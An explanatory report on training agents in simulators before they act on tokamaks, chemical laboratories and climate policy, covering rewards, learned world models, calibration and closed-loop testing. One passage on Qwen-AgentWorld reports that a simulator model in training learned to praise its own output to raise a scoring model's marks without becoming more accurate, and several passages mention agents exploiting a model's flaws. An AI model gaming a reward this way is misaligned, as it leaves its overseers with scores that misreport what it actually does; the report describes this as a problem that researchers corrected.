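# Training agents in simulators before they act on experiments and the climate

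## Why agents practise in simulators before acting on real systems

Simulator training lets a computer program practise in software before it acts on something real, such as a chemical plant or a fusion reactor. The program, called an *agent*, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. The software is a *simulator*, which here means any program that computes a system's next state from its present state and an action. Engineers use simulators when real trials are too slow or expensive, or when nobody could undo a bad one. Climate researchers also use agents to search simulated futures for climate policies that no one could first test on the planet.

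Fusion research is an unusually clear example. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into charged particles. Coils around the vessel produce some of these fields, and a controller has to adjust the coils thousands of times a second to keep the plasma in shape. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues built such a controller for DIII-D, a mid-size tokamak in San Diego, and trained it entirely in simulation (*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, 2025).

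Time on DIII-D is scarce. The machine runs in "shots" of a few seconds each, and had completed just over 200,000 in its history, according to General Atomics' *DIII-D National Fusion Facility Achieves Historic Operational Milestone* (2024). Sonker, Hu and colleagues had two shots to test another learned controller, and they describe access as "competitive and rare" in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026).

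A bad shot can also damage the machine. In a disruption, the magnetic confinement fails and the plasma's energy goes into the machine. In ITER, the much larger international tokamak under construction in France, disruptions could cause severe melting of components and mechanical strain that shortens the life of the whole device, according to ITER's *Disruption mitigation*. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, adds that operators of machines that size must limit even the number of disruptions that a protection system has softened. An agent that learns by making mistakes is therefore poorly suited to training on such a machine.

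### How the controller learns

The *state* is the full condition of the system at one moment: the currents in the coils, the outline of the plasma, its temperature and pressure at every depth. The DIII-D controller never sees all of that. It receives noisy readings from magnetic probes, wire loops and the coils, and its *action* is a set of 18 commands to the coils' power supplies. The rule that turns readings into commands is the *policy*, in this case a small neural network. (A climate policy is a different thing, a government's measure, and always appears here with its adjective.)

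A *reward* is a number that scores each step. Subbotin and colleagues measured how far three features of the plasma lay from their targets: its outline, its magnetic centre, and the "X-point" where the boundary field line crosses itself. Each distance Δ, in centimetres, became a score

r(Δ) = 2 / (1 + 19^(Δ/8)),

which is 1 for a perfect match, about 0.37 at 4 cm and 0.1 at 8 cm. The combined reward stayed close to the worst of the three scores, so the agent could not buy a neat outline with a misplaced centre. If the plasma strayed more than 16 cm, the practice run ended.

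*Reinforcement learning* adjusts a policy by trial and error to raise its expected total reward. This total is usually discounted, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is the *effective horizon*, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count for much. The DIII-D agent used γ = 0.9, which gives a horizon of ten steps, and acted once per simulated millisecond, so it was in effect optimizing the next 10 milliseconds. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes the first magnetic controller of this kind to run on a tokamak, the Swiss machine TCV. That controller acted ten times as often with γ = 0.99, so its horizon was a hundred steps, which is also 10 milliseconds.

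On average the DIII-D agent needed about 500,000 steps of practice, or 500 seconds of plasma. Practice runs lasted at most one second, so it needed at least 500 of them. On the real machine, at one run per shot, that would have been a four-hundredth of all the shots DIII-D has ever run, to train one controller for one target shape. In many of the early runs, the agent would have had little control of the plasma. In simulation, the whole training took less than a day on a cluster with 512 processor threads, and losing the plasma did no harm.

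### From building the simulator to correcting it

The work runs in a cycle, and the DIII-D project went through most of it. The project started with a simulator called NSFsim, which solves equations for the balance between magnetic force and plasma pressure, for the currents in the coils, and for the flow of heat and particles. Subbotin's team added a model of the power supplies and took starting conditions from real shots.

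The next step is to test the simulator. Comparing its predictions with recorded shots is only a limited test. *From Forecasting to Feedback* (2026) warns that a simulator that is accurate on recorded runs may not stay accurate once a policy acts inside it and the policy's own actions determine what happens next.

After training, the team deployed the policy cautiously. DIII-D's ordinary controller ran the first part of each shot, which was used for other experiments, and the new policy took over at the end, at first for half a second and later for three seconds. The policy held the plasma's centre in place, but in a shot with more heating than the reference case, the outer edge moved markedly closer to the wall. Across the first session's tests, errors in shape and centre position grew as the plasma's pressure rose.

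The errors rose with pressure probably because the agent had practised mostly on low-pressure plasmas. The simulator had no model of the external heating beams, so the plasma cooled in every run. For the second session's controllers, the team took measured temperature and density profiles, scaled them by a random factor of up to four, and held them fixed through each run, so that practice included plasmas that stayed hot. The new controllers kept errors within 1.5 cm for the plasma's shape and 1 cm for its centre, and the errors no longer rose with pressure.

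The corrected simulator may not account for the whole improvement, because the later controllers also started from a different reference shot and a larger set of recorded plasmas. Subbotin and colleagues also do not say that the first session's faults prompted the change. Still, the work shows the sequence that matters for the rest of the report: build, test, train, deploy, measure, correct, and train again. The second session left an error for the next round to address, since the X-point's height was still off by around 4 cm. The team attributed this to currents at the plasma's edge that training had not covered.

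People made the corrections at DIII-D, but much current research aims to have the agent make such corrections itself. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of over 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve the highest of their three capability levels for systems that revise their own model when its predictions fail against new evidence. They also give a reason to expect pairing an agent with a model to work. The agent uses the model to look ahead, and when it acts, it collects data from the same situations in which its decisions depend on the model being right.

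### Yang's case for learned world models

In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026), Sherry Yang of New York University extends the reasoning from single controllers to AI agents in general. She notes that reinforcement learning has produced superhuman results in areas such as Go and competition mathematics, where trials are fast and cheap. A robot, by contrast, moves only as fast as its motors allow, one action in machine-learning engineering may mean training a model for days, and a scientific result can take months to validate. She argues that the bottleneck is now how slow and expensive it is to take an action and observe its reward, rather than the learning algorithms, which are arguably good enough already.

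Slow results can harm learning as well as delay it. While an agent waits for the outcome of an action, training on other data keeps changing its policy, so the reward reflects a choice made by an outdated policy. The standard correction is to weight each old result by the new policy's probability of taking that action, divided by the old policy's probability. Small changes in these probabilities compound, so if each update raises a probability by 5%, fifty updates multiply it by more than eleven. Then either a few heavily weighted results dominate the learning, or the algorithm clips the extreme ratios and learns almost nothing from those results. Yang points out that the problem is worst for expensive actions, which are rare and often consequential.

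Her remedy is a *world model*, a simulator learned from data rather than written from equations. By her definition, it predicts the next state and the reward, and also generates realistic tasks to practise on. The agent would do most of its practice in the world model and use the real system sparingly, to gather data and check its work. Its measurements would then help improve both the world model and the agent.

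The paper is a position paper, and its evidence falls short of its ambitious claims. Yang's own new result is that video world models predict video better as they grow from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, as measured by training loss. This does not show whether agents trained inside larger models do better in the real world. Yang calls real-world performance without further training the gold standard. She concedes that experimental science offers little data to learn from and that errors compound over long predictions. Agents may also exploit the model's flaws, which is known as model exploitation.

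### The two alternatives she rejects

An agent can avoid simulators by learning only from recorded data. Its policy then inherits no simulator errors, because every transition in the records really happened. Yang objects that this approach has to use pessimistic estimates for any action the records do not cover, and that the methods are unstable in training and sensitive to their settings. She adds that plain imitation of experts fails in unfamiliar situations.

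The best evidence for recorded data again comes from DIII-D. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) used records of roughly 18,000 shots to compare 13 methods for controlling how fast the plasma spins at each depth, which physics simulators do not model accurately enough. EDAC, the best method that never practised in a model, had an average error of 32.1, against 36.5 for imitation and 29.5 for a policy that practised in a world model built from the same records. This ranking may be unreliable, because the team scored every method inside the world model in which the winner had practised. Several other methods that practised in a model, but with added caution about uncertain predictions, did far worse than imitation.

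The winning policy then ran on the real machine for one shot. It followed the changes in its targets, but with a steady offset. Sonker and colleagues attribute the offset more to the sensors than to the model, since the policy had practised on smooth profiles reconstructed after each shot but received noisy live estimates during the real one.

This study also shows that Yang's distinction between recorded data and world models is less clear than her argument suggests. Fusion researchers use the term "offline reinforcement learning" for both, as long as the agent learns nothing from new trials. They also use simulators to evaluate agents trained without one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026), a benchmark for methods that learn from past shots, tests them in an environment built from past shots because trial and error on a real device is "costly and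 risky". The remaining difference is whether new measurements are ever fed back into the model.

Yang also rejects hand-written simulators, which she considers brittle. Real experiments contain complications that nobody coded, and a policy trained without them may fail when they arise. The TCV work is the strongest evidence against her view. Degrave and colleagues trained policies in 5,000 parallel copies of a physics simulator for one to three days, then ran them on the tokamak with no further tuning. In the basic test, the plasma's outline stayed within 0.75 cm of its target on average, where 2 cm would have been acceptable. They then tried "droplets", two separate plasmas in one vessel, and held them for the full 200 milliseconds of the attempt.

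The researchers had considered using TCV's archive of past experiments. Equations still apply to a plasma shape that no one has made before, but the archive holds little or no data on it, so a world model learned from the archive would have had the same gap.

The choice between learned and written simulators seems to depend more on the quantity being controlled than on the general merits of either kind. Physicists understand how coils shape a plasma well enough to write equations for it. Temperature and rotation inside the plasma are harder to model, and Sonker and colleagues, in a later study, criticise physics simulators of them as slow, unreliable and laborious to tune to a particular machine. Yang's blanket preference for learned models therefore suits the control of temperature and rotation better than the control of shape.

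### Repeatable laboratories, one Earth

We have assumed so far that the agent can eventually try its policy and that someone can try again if it fails. Laboratories mostly allow this, so researchers can use simple checks to separate the effect of a policy from luck. Before a test with extra heating, Degrave and colleagues ran the same controller towards the same targets without it, and the two shots were similar in the period before the heating came on.

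A laboratory experiment can be repeated, but there are limits on how often and how exactly. DIII-D's records span more than a decade of upgrades, and Sonker and colleagues note that the commands from an old shot no longer reproduce it. A reactor-scale tokamak will tolerate fewer failures than a research machine.

An experiment on the real climate cannot be repeated. Suppose a government adopts a policy that an agent found in a simulator, and warming slows over the next ten years. There is no second Earth without the policy to compare against, and natural swings in temperature can hide or mimic an effect over a single decade. Much of the response takes longer than that to appear, because the oceans take up heat slowly. If the simulator was wrong about an ice sheet, people may not discover the error until the ice has gone, and it will not grow back within the decision-makers' lifetimes.

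Climate scientists have some substitutes for experiments on the real Earth. They can run a simulator many times from slightly different starting weather to see how much of a result is due to chance within that simulator, though this cannot reveal an error that all the runs share. They can also test simulators against the past, including natural events such as the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, which cooled the planet for a year or two. But they cannot choose the size or timing of an eruption, and a proposed intervention may have no similar precedent.

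The effective horizon changes too. For an agent that acts once a year with γ = 0.9, a reward fifty years away has a weight of about 0.005, so the agent would almost ignore the period when most of the consequences occur. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the weight to 0.6, but the agent must then rely on the simulator's predictions half a century ahead. The DIII-D policy, by comparison, received new sensor readings every quarter of a millisecond and could correct errors long before they grew. Yang's advice to use the real system sparingly depends on each interaction being small and its result arriving in time to improve the model, whereas the first full trial of a climate policy is its deployment.

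## Choosing and building the simulator

The builder first decides how the simulator will compute the next state. Suppose a starting material turns into a product in a flask, faster at higher temperatures, and an agent sets the temperature and decides when to stop. The builder could solve equations for the reaction, fit a neural network to records of earlier runs, combine the two, or have a language model describe what a chemist would observe.

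### Four ways to compute the next state

A simulator based on equations stores the amount of starting material, x, and subtracts whatever reacts in a short interval. If the material reacts at a rate of k per second, one step of Δt seconds is

x_new = x − k·x·Δt.

This kind of simulator needs little data, only the starting amounts and constants such as k, and it gives sensible answers for temperatures nobody has tried, as long as the equations still hold there. How long it takes to run depends on how much physics the equations contain. Simulating the flask takes a fraction of a second. A density functional theory calculation, which estimates a material's properties from quantum mechanics, takes hours and gives only a proxy for whether the material is stable, as Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. These simulators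 fail where the equations leave something out, such as the heating beams missing from the DIII-D simulator.

A network trained on records takes the state and the action as a list of numbers, passes them through layers of weights, and outputs the next state. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the recorded next states. The records must be plentiful, as they were for plasma rotation at DIII-D, and the actions in them must vary. If chemists always ran the flask at 350 K, the network will still output a prediction for 370 K, but with no records to base it on. Each step takes the same few multiplications however complicated the physics is, which is why climate researchers train fast *emulators* of slow climate models. Errors build up over a long run because each prediction becomes the input to the next.

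Hybrid simulators use equations for what scientists understand and a network for the rest. In the flask, equations could track matter and heat while a network supplies the reaction rate, so the records would only have to cover the rate. A network used this way cannot create matter, as it could if it corrected the final amounts. A hybrid takes about as long to run as its slower part. Its network can also compensate for a mistake in the equations in a way that is right only under the conditions in the records, and this failure is hard to notice.

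A language model simulates each step by continuing a text. The prompt contains a description of the environment, everything that has happened so far and the latest action, and no separate variable stores the state. The model then generates the next observation, such as the output of a command or a report that a solution has turned blue.

Researchers at the Southern University of Science and Technology, Microsoft Research and elsewhere trained small language models to simulate text games in this way, according to The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds*. The models predicted the next state correctly over 99% of the time in a household game and about 98.6% in a science-laboratory game, but only about 70% in a puzzle game. Accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 recorded runs in the structured games, but kept improving up to 70,000 in a simulated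 shop. The laboratory figure is weak evidence about real laboratories, since the game is itself a program and the model only had to imitate its rules.

At 98.6% accuracy per step, a 30-step run would be entirely correct about two times in three if errors were independent. But plans made in the simulated versions of the structured games succeeded in the originals at over 90% of the normal rate, so many of the errors were probably harmless. For the shop, the average was about 70%, rising to nearly 100% when the researchers started each simulation from real observations. Language models seem to fail most when the prompt doesn't fully specify the state and they fill the gap with something plausible. Long runs also take a lot of compute, because each step depends on the whole history.

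### Fitting the constants to measurements

*Calibration* means fitting a simulator's parameters to measurements. Suppose a chemist holds the flask at 350 K (77 °C) and measures the remaining starting material at three different times. The equation above implies that a fraction e^(−kt) remains after t seconds, so k is the only unknown. The builder tries several values of k and, for each one, adds up the squared differences between the predictions and the measurements.

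| k per second | Left after 600 s | After 1,200 s | After 1,800 s | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.41 | |
| 0.0004 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.0135 |
| 0.0005 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.0002 |
| 0.0006 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.0105 |

The best value is very close to 0.0005. But the agent chooses the temperature, so the simulator also has to include how k changes with it. Chemists usually use the Arrhenius equation,

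k = A·e^(−E/RT),

where T is the temperature in kelvin, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), E is the energy barrier that the reaction has to cross, and A is a constant of the reaction. There are now two unknowns, and the measurements at 350 K fix only one combination of them. A barrier of 50 kilojoules per mole with A = 1.45 × 10⁴ gives k = 0.0005 at 350 K. So does a barrier of 100 with A = 4.2 × 10¹¹. The two simulators fit the data equally well.

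The two simulators disagree as soon as the agent raises the temperature. After 600 seconds at 370 K, the one with the lower barrier predicts that 47% of the starting material remains, and the one with the higher barrier predicts 15%. An agent trained with the higher barrier might stop the reaction at that point, which would leave nearly half the material unreacted if the lower barrier is correct. Training with the lower barrier when the higher one is correct is more dangerous. At 390 K, the reaction is almost six times as fast with the higher barrier, so if it gives off heat, a cooling system that was adequate in simulation could fail in the laboratory.

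A single run at 370 K would settle the matter, while more measurements at 350 K would not, however precise they were. If 30% remained after 600 seconds, k at 370 K would be about 0.0020 and the barrier about 75 kilojoules per mole, so both of the original simulators would be wrong. The same problem affects learned networks, which can match the same records in far more ways because they have far more parameters. In either case, a close fit to old data is weak evidence about the effect of an action that is not in the data.

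### ChemWorld and its hidden laws

*ChemWorld* (Qiu, Li and Wang, 2026) presents a chemical simulator in which researchers can create this kind of ambiguity on purpose. The simulator, released in August 2026, consists of equation-based components that researchers assemble into a "world". The reaction component uses the Arrhenius equation. Others handle heating, the separation of liquids, crystallization, distillation, flow through a reactor, and electrochemistry. A compiler checks that the chosen components fit together and rejects those that don't, for instance because their units don't match.

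In each world, the agent receives the task, the permitted operations, the instruments and a budget of time, sample and measurements. The rate laws and material properties are hidden, and the agent can learn about them only by experimenting. A researcher can therefore change one hidden law without changing what the agent receives.

In one such pair of worlds, Qiu and colleagues changed how a product divides between two liquid layers, replacing a response of K^1.00 with K^1.75, where K describes how strongly the product favours the organic layer. In a simplified example where K is 4 and the layers have equal volumes, the change would raise the share of product in the organic layer from 80% to 92%. The team ran the same actions with the same random noise in both worlds, an exact match that no physical laboratory could achieve, so any difference in the results came from the changed law.

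ChemWorld treats failures as part of the experiment. The program checks every action before running it and every result before accepting it. In one planned test, the first action was to separate two layers that had not yet formed. The program cancelled the step, charged its cost to the budget and restored the previous state, including that of the random-number generator, so that the mistake could not alter later measurement noise. The remaining 18 actions then completed the experiment.

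All 64 reference worlds and all 52 newly generated ones passed the team's tests, which only compare the software with its own specification. Qiu and colleagues did not calibrate the instruments to real devices, compare agents, or test whether anything an agent learns in ChemWorld transfers to a laboratory. One agent completed one experiment of 15 actions, which shows that an agent can operate the interface. For now, ChemWorld is therefore better suited to studying whether agents notice that a law has changed than to preparing them for a particular laboratory.

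### Handling equipment and choosing experiments

When ChemWorld accepts a command to transfer a liquid, it moves the liquid itself, so the agent has to decide what to do next but never has to grip the flask. *LabUtopia* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the gripping. Its policies receive camera images and control the joints of a robot arm that picks up beakers, pours and presses buttons.

LabUtopia is an unusual hybrid of a physics engine, which computes the motion of solids and liquids, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, which infers the products and colour changes of reactions using a database of 200 substances. A wrong colour could mislead an agent choosing reagents, though it would hardly matter to a robot learning to pour.

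Li and colleagues trained two kinds of policy to imitate demonstrations, with 150 demonstrations for each task. The better one closed a drawer in 97% of attempts. But in a long beaker-cleaning task, its success rate fell from 99% at the first stage to under 2% at the seventh, as small errors accumulated. When the team trained it on objects of varied sizes and then tested it on unfamiliar ones, it picked them up in under 2% of attempts. The team trained and tested the policies only in simulation.

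*DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) tests how agents choose experiments by setting them 120 tasks in a virtual world. In each task, the agent must form a hypothesis, design and run experiments, and act on the conclusion. Human scientists found the tasks hard but solvable, while the agents of 2024 failed most of them. Those agents are now several generations old, so the result is better evidence of how hard the tasks are than of what current systems can do.

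*Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SciDisco, which trains agents to choose analyses instead. In each of its 1,686 environments, the agent writes code to test a hypothesis on existing data. In one task, it tests whether flu-like illness in a particular age group helps predict the total number of cases in a later week. A hidden checklist sets out the steps of a sound analysis, and the agent earns an equal share of the reward for each accepted step. This training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on a data-science benchmark from 32% to 56%, compared with 50% when the reward depended on the run as a whole.

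The SciDisco agent cannot order a new measurement, so it never learns when one would be worth the cost. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that passing their checks does not show that an agent has discovered anything new. None of these simulators trains an agent to do all of the work that an autonomous laboratory would need.

### Qwen-AgentWorld's case for simulated practice

The boldest claim for simulated practice comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which Zuo, Xiao and colleagues in Alibaba's Qwen group published in June 2026. They report that an agent that practised in a language-model simulator outperformed one that practised in the real environment. Their two simulators cover seven kinds of software environment, including command-line terminals, web search, code repositories and Android phones.

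Training drew on more than 10 million recorded interactions and had three stages. In the first, the models learned from recorded interactions and from specialist texts, on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control, to predict what environments return. Many recorded turns contain almost no information, so the team gave them little weight. When a tool merely repeated its input, for example, only 5% of the text counted towards training. The second stage used 7,094 examples to teach the models to reason in writing before each prediction.

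The third stage was reinforcement learning. Another language model scored each prediction on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency with earlier steps, and for some of the data a program checked the answer exactly. The model being trained learned to praise its own output in its predictions, which raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate. The team countered this by using the exact checks and giving the scoring model stricter instructions.

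On 2,170 steps recorded from real environments, the larger simulator scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for the model it started from and 58.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It scored lowest on web search, at 37.8, yet an agent learning web search improved more with simulated searches than with real ones. Zuo and colleagues trained one copy of a 35-billion-parameter agent with a live search engine and another with simulated searches in invented worlds, whose facts exist nowhere on the web. They then tested both on real searches that required filling in tables, using F1, a score that rewards filling in the required cells and penalizes wrong entries. Within the first 60 training steps, the agent's score rose from 34.0 to 50.3 with simulated practice and to 45.6 with the live engine.

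This is a real transfer result, but the advantage probably came from harder exercises rather than accurate simulation. The team had instructed the simulator to leave full answers out of its search summaries. The agent that practised there learned to open the pages themselves about 4 times per task, up from 2.5. With the live engine, the number fell to 1.5, because the real summaries often contained enough. Zuo and colleagues report no run in which they shortened the live engine's summaries in the same way, which might have closed the gap.

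Their other experiments also suggest that the design of the exercises matters. On Tool Decathlon, a test of multi-step work with software tools, ordinary simulated practice lowered the agent's score from 32.4 to 31.5, while practice with planned errors and incomplete results raised it to 36.1. The quality of the simulator matters too. An agent's score on one benchmark rose from 47.9 to 55.0 after it practised in 4,000 office-style environments simulated by Qwen-AgentWorld, but was 47.8 when a general-purpose model simulated them. Neither experiment included an agent that practised in the real environment, so the claim that simulated practice beat real practice rests on one benchmark, one size of agent and a short stretch of training.

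### Why physical experiments differ

An invented world can teach a search agent well because the agent is learning how to search and will look up the true facts later. Laboratory work is different because knowing the facts is a large part of the skill. An agent that practises with an invented energy barrier learns the wrong temperature for a reaction, and discovering the error uses up real material.

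The scoring of Qwen-AgentWorld also accepted any plausible value for details that no simulator could reproduce, such as a process number or software version. That is reasonable for a terminal, where such details rarely affect what the agent should do next. But a simulated reaction could plausibly yield 60% when the real one yields 20%, and that difference may decide whether the experiment is worth running.

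Data from physical experiments are also scarce and slow to arrive, as Yang acknowledges. Bisht and colleagues point out that someone must interpret a result before it counts as evidence. They also argue that published papers, from which language models learn much of their science, leave out failed attempts and practical knowledge that chemists rarely write down. As evidence that the missing failures matter, they cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did.

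Chu and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey. Engineers can often check a model of physical motion against equations or a trusted simulator, but where scientists only partly understand the mechanism, they usually have to test their models by experiment. A language model may still simulate the laboratory's software well, such as its booking system or an instrument's control program. Where equations with measured constants exist, they are the safer choice for simulating the reaction itself.

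### What the builder has to include

The builder of any kind of simulator has to decide which variables it will track. A useful rule is to include anything that can affect the reward, a sensor reading or a failure. For the flask, this means tracking the temperature of the contents as well as the heater's setting, because a reaction that gives off heat can make the contents hotter than the heater. But each extra variable adds constants to calibrate, and a constant that nobody has measured may do more harm than a missing detail.

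The time step must be short enough to follow the fastest process that matters. At 390 K, with the higher of the two energy barriers, k is about 0.017 per second. With a one-minute step, the simple update would give 102% of the starting material reacting in the first minute, when the true answer under the same law is 64%. The agent can act less often than the simulator updates, because the program can take many small steps between decisions. But the interval between decisions should match the real equipment, including its delays.

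The simulated actions should also match what the real equipment can do. If the simulated flask can jump from 350 to 390 K instantly, the agent will learn schedules that no heater can follow. The DIII-D team added a model of the power supplies because the current in a coil takes time to respond to a command.

Simulated sensors should return readings with the same noise and gaps as real ones, not the simulator's exact internal state. LabUtopia leaves out depth images by default because real cameras measure depth poorly through glass. If a measurement uses up resources in the laboratory, it should also do so in the simulator. ChemWorld deducts sample and time for each measurement, so the agent has to consider whether another reading is worth it.

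Failure states are easy to neglect because a program can always be restarted. ChemWorld restores the flask after a rejected operation, which keeps its records clean, but someone who drains a real separating funnel too early cannot undo the mistake. An agent that has practised only with reversible mistakes may treat all mistakes as minor. Before it works with real equipment, its simulator should include contaminated samples, cracked glass and reactions that boil over, and should end the run when they happen.

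## Testing whether the simulator predicts the effects of actions

A simulator can forecast recorded runs perfectly and still be wrong about what an agent's actions do. Suppose the reaction in the flask gives off heat, so that without cooling any deviation from the target temperature grows by 20% a minute. An existing controller measures the deviation, x, once a minute and applies enough cooling, u, to subtract half of it:

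x_new = 1.2x − u, with u = 0.5x, so x_new = 0.7x.

Every recorded deviation therefore shrinks by 30% a minute. A learned model can match these recordings exactly with the rule x_new = 0.7x, which omits the cooling. An agent trained in that model, with a small penalty for using coolant, would learn to switch the cooling off, since deviations in the simulated flask shrink without it. In the real flask, a deviation of 1 °C would then grow to 6 °C in ten minutes and 38 °C in twenty.

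### What recordings leave out

The old controller in this example always gave the same response to the same temperature, and a controller with a fixed rule "supplies no evidence" about the actions it never takes, according to *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on learned simulators for robots. As with the flask's energy barrier, more data of the same kind would not help, but a single unusual action would. If someone turned the cooling off for a minute at a deviation of 2 °C, the deviation would rise to 2.4 °C, but the model predicts that it would fall to 1.4 °C. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves more generally that some environments produce identical recordings but have different best policies, and that one well-chosen action can distinguish them.

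Most controllers vary more than this one, but regular patterns in their actions can still mislead a model. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *IADD-TR*, give the example of a self-driving car that accelerates near the start of its route and brakes near the end. Its records show braking mostly at positions far along the road, so a model trained on too few records may predict that braking moves the car forward.

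*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for learning the effects of actions from records. The actions must vary enough, and nothing unrecorded may have influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose a chemist turns up the cooling after seeing foam, a sign of a runaway reaction that no sensor records. The records would then link strong cooling with runaway reactions.

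The states have to vary as well as the actions. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that a new policy usually takes the system to states that were rare when the data were collected. The model's average error on the old data is therefore a poor guide to its error in use. Suppose a model is off by 0.1 °C in ordinary conditions and by 5 °C in conditions that make up 1% of the recordings, so that its average error on the recordings is about 0.15 °C. If the new policy spends 30% of its time in the rare conditions, the average error rises to almost 1.6 °C, even though the model hasn't changed.

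In *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing*, Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky (2026) trained a network to predict the peak surface temperature of steel under a moving laser. A controller had to keep this temperature between 760 and 800 K. At a sharp corner, where the laser returns to metal it has just heated, the network's prediction was 91 K too low, more than twice the width of the permitted range. Its 320 training runs, all from a slower physics simulation, had followed mostly smooth paths. When the team used paths full of sharp turns for 40% of the runs, keeping the total at 320, the error fell to 1.4 K.

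Random actions widen the range of states in the training data, but they rarely produce the states that a skilled policy reaches. Plotzki and Peitz (2026), in *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Bénard convection*, simulated a fluid that circulates in four rolling cells when heated from below. An agent controlled 12 heaters to reduce the flow of heat, and its best strategy was to merge the four cells into two. Random heating rarely merges the cells, so a model trained on random actions could not predict the two-cell states. A policy trained in that model lowered the heat-flow measure from 4.00 to 3.31, compared with 2.74 for a policy trained on the full equations. When the model was trained on the improving policy's own runs, the policy reached 2.97, but the model was less accurate about the four-cell states where every run begins. The training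 data therefore need to include the states a policy passes through on the way to good control as well as the ones it ends in.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An *open-loop test* starts the simulator from a recorded state, gives it the recorded actions and compares its predictions with what happened. In a *closed-loop test*, the policy chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. The same policy must also run on the real system or in a *reference simulator*, a slower and more trusted one, because the faulty flask model would look perfect if the policy ran only inside it. A recording cannot replace this second run because, as Sonker and colleagues explain, once the policy departs from the recorded action, the next recorded reading shows the result of an action the policy did not take.

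Open-loop tests are more informative when they run long enough for errors to build up. Sonker's model of DIII-D plasmas explained 94% of the variation in the plasma's state, averaged over 27 variables, when predicting one step (20 milliseconds) ahead, and 63% when predicting twenty steps ahead. The policies trained in the model then controlled the real plasma for 2.5 seconds, or 125 steps.

How fast such errors grow depends on the system. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a simple bound for a fixed sequence of actions. If each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and the real system multiplies any existing difference by at most L per step, then after k steps the error is at most

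ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, the limit is 0.1 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1 and 11.6 for L = 1.1. Experiments in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) fit this pattern, since the error soon levelled off in simple, stable systems.

A closed-loop test can reverse the ranking from an open-loop test, because a policy that keeps receiving measurements from the real system can correct for a poor long-range forecast. Suppose a second model of the flask, x_new = 1.2x − 1.05u, has the right form but overstates the cooling by 5%. When this model is run on the old controller's recorded commands, its error grows by about 20% a minute, and after twenty minutes its forecast is off by almost twice the starting deviation. The model that leaves out the cooling has no error on this test. But a policy trained in the second model would remove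 about 95% of any real deviation within a minute, while a policy trained in the model without cooling would let the flask overheat.

### How often forecasting and control disagree

Engineers often train a model to predict accurately when they want it to control a system well, but more accurate predictions do not always lead to better control. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. *Smart Predict-Then-Control* (2025) describes a four-rotor drone following a path in wind. The drone strayed from its path by roughly 20 cm with the model that had the lowest prediction error, compared with 6 cm with the best model for control.

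The same thing happened on real hardware in *Structured Residual Dynamics Augmented Predictive Control for Indirect Drone-Ball Manipulation* (2026). A plain neural network predicted recorded motion better than a more structured model, but the structured model gave better tracking overall. The paper gives a plausible explanation but does not confirm it. A controller chooses between slightly different commands, so it depends on how the predicted motion changes with the command, and a model with a small average error can still predict those changes badly.

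A model that forecasts better can also be more useful for control. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a learned model ranked eight robot policies in the same order as the reference simulator, and its estimated success rates were all within 7 percentage points of the reference. A rival model underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, which would make it unreliable for picking the best one. *Token-World* (2026) reports that a model with better open-loop forecasts also gave success rates that correlated more strongly with the reference rates (0.79 against 0.58). These results are encouraging for comparing existing policies, but they are weaker evidence about a policy trained inside the model, which may exploit the model's errors.

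Many researchers don't run even the easier check. Yu and colleagues surveyed about forty papers on models for uses such as training or evaluating policies, and found that only about a dozen measured whether the model ranked fixed policies correctly.

### Sixteen models of one tokamak

*From Forecasting to Feedback* tests the link between forecasting and control more systematically than most papers. Its reference simulator solves equations for the plasma and coils of EXL-50U, a compact Chinese tokamak. The team calibrated the simulator to one real shot, then used it to generate four sets of training data. The plasma's physical properties varied in two sets and stayed fixed in the other two. Within each pair, one set held the target plasma current constant and the other ramped it up or down. The same controller collected all the data, with random variations added to its commands.

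The team trained 16 models, using 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 runs from each of the four sets. They tested each model open-loop on new runs from all four kinds of condition and divided the error in each variable by that variable's normal spread. More data from narrow conditions did not produce a better general model. With the narrowest set, going from 500 to 5,000 runs cut the error on similar runs from 0.345 to 0.135, but the average error in the other three conditions rose from 0.960 to 1.060. Only the set that varied both physics and current gave a lower average error with every increase in size.

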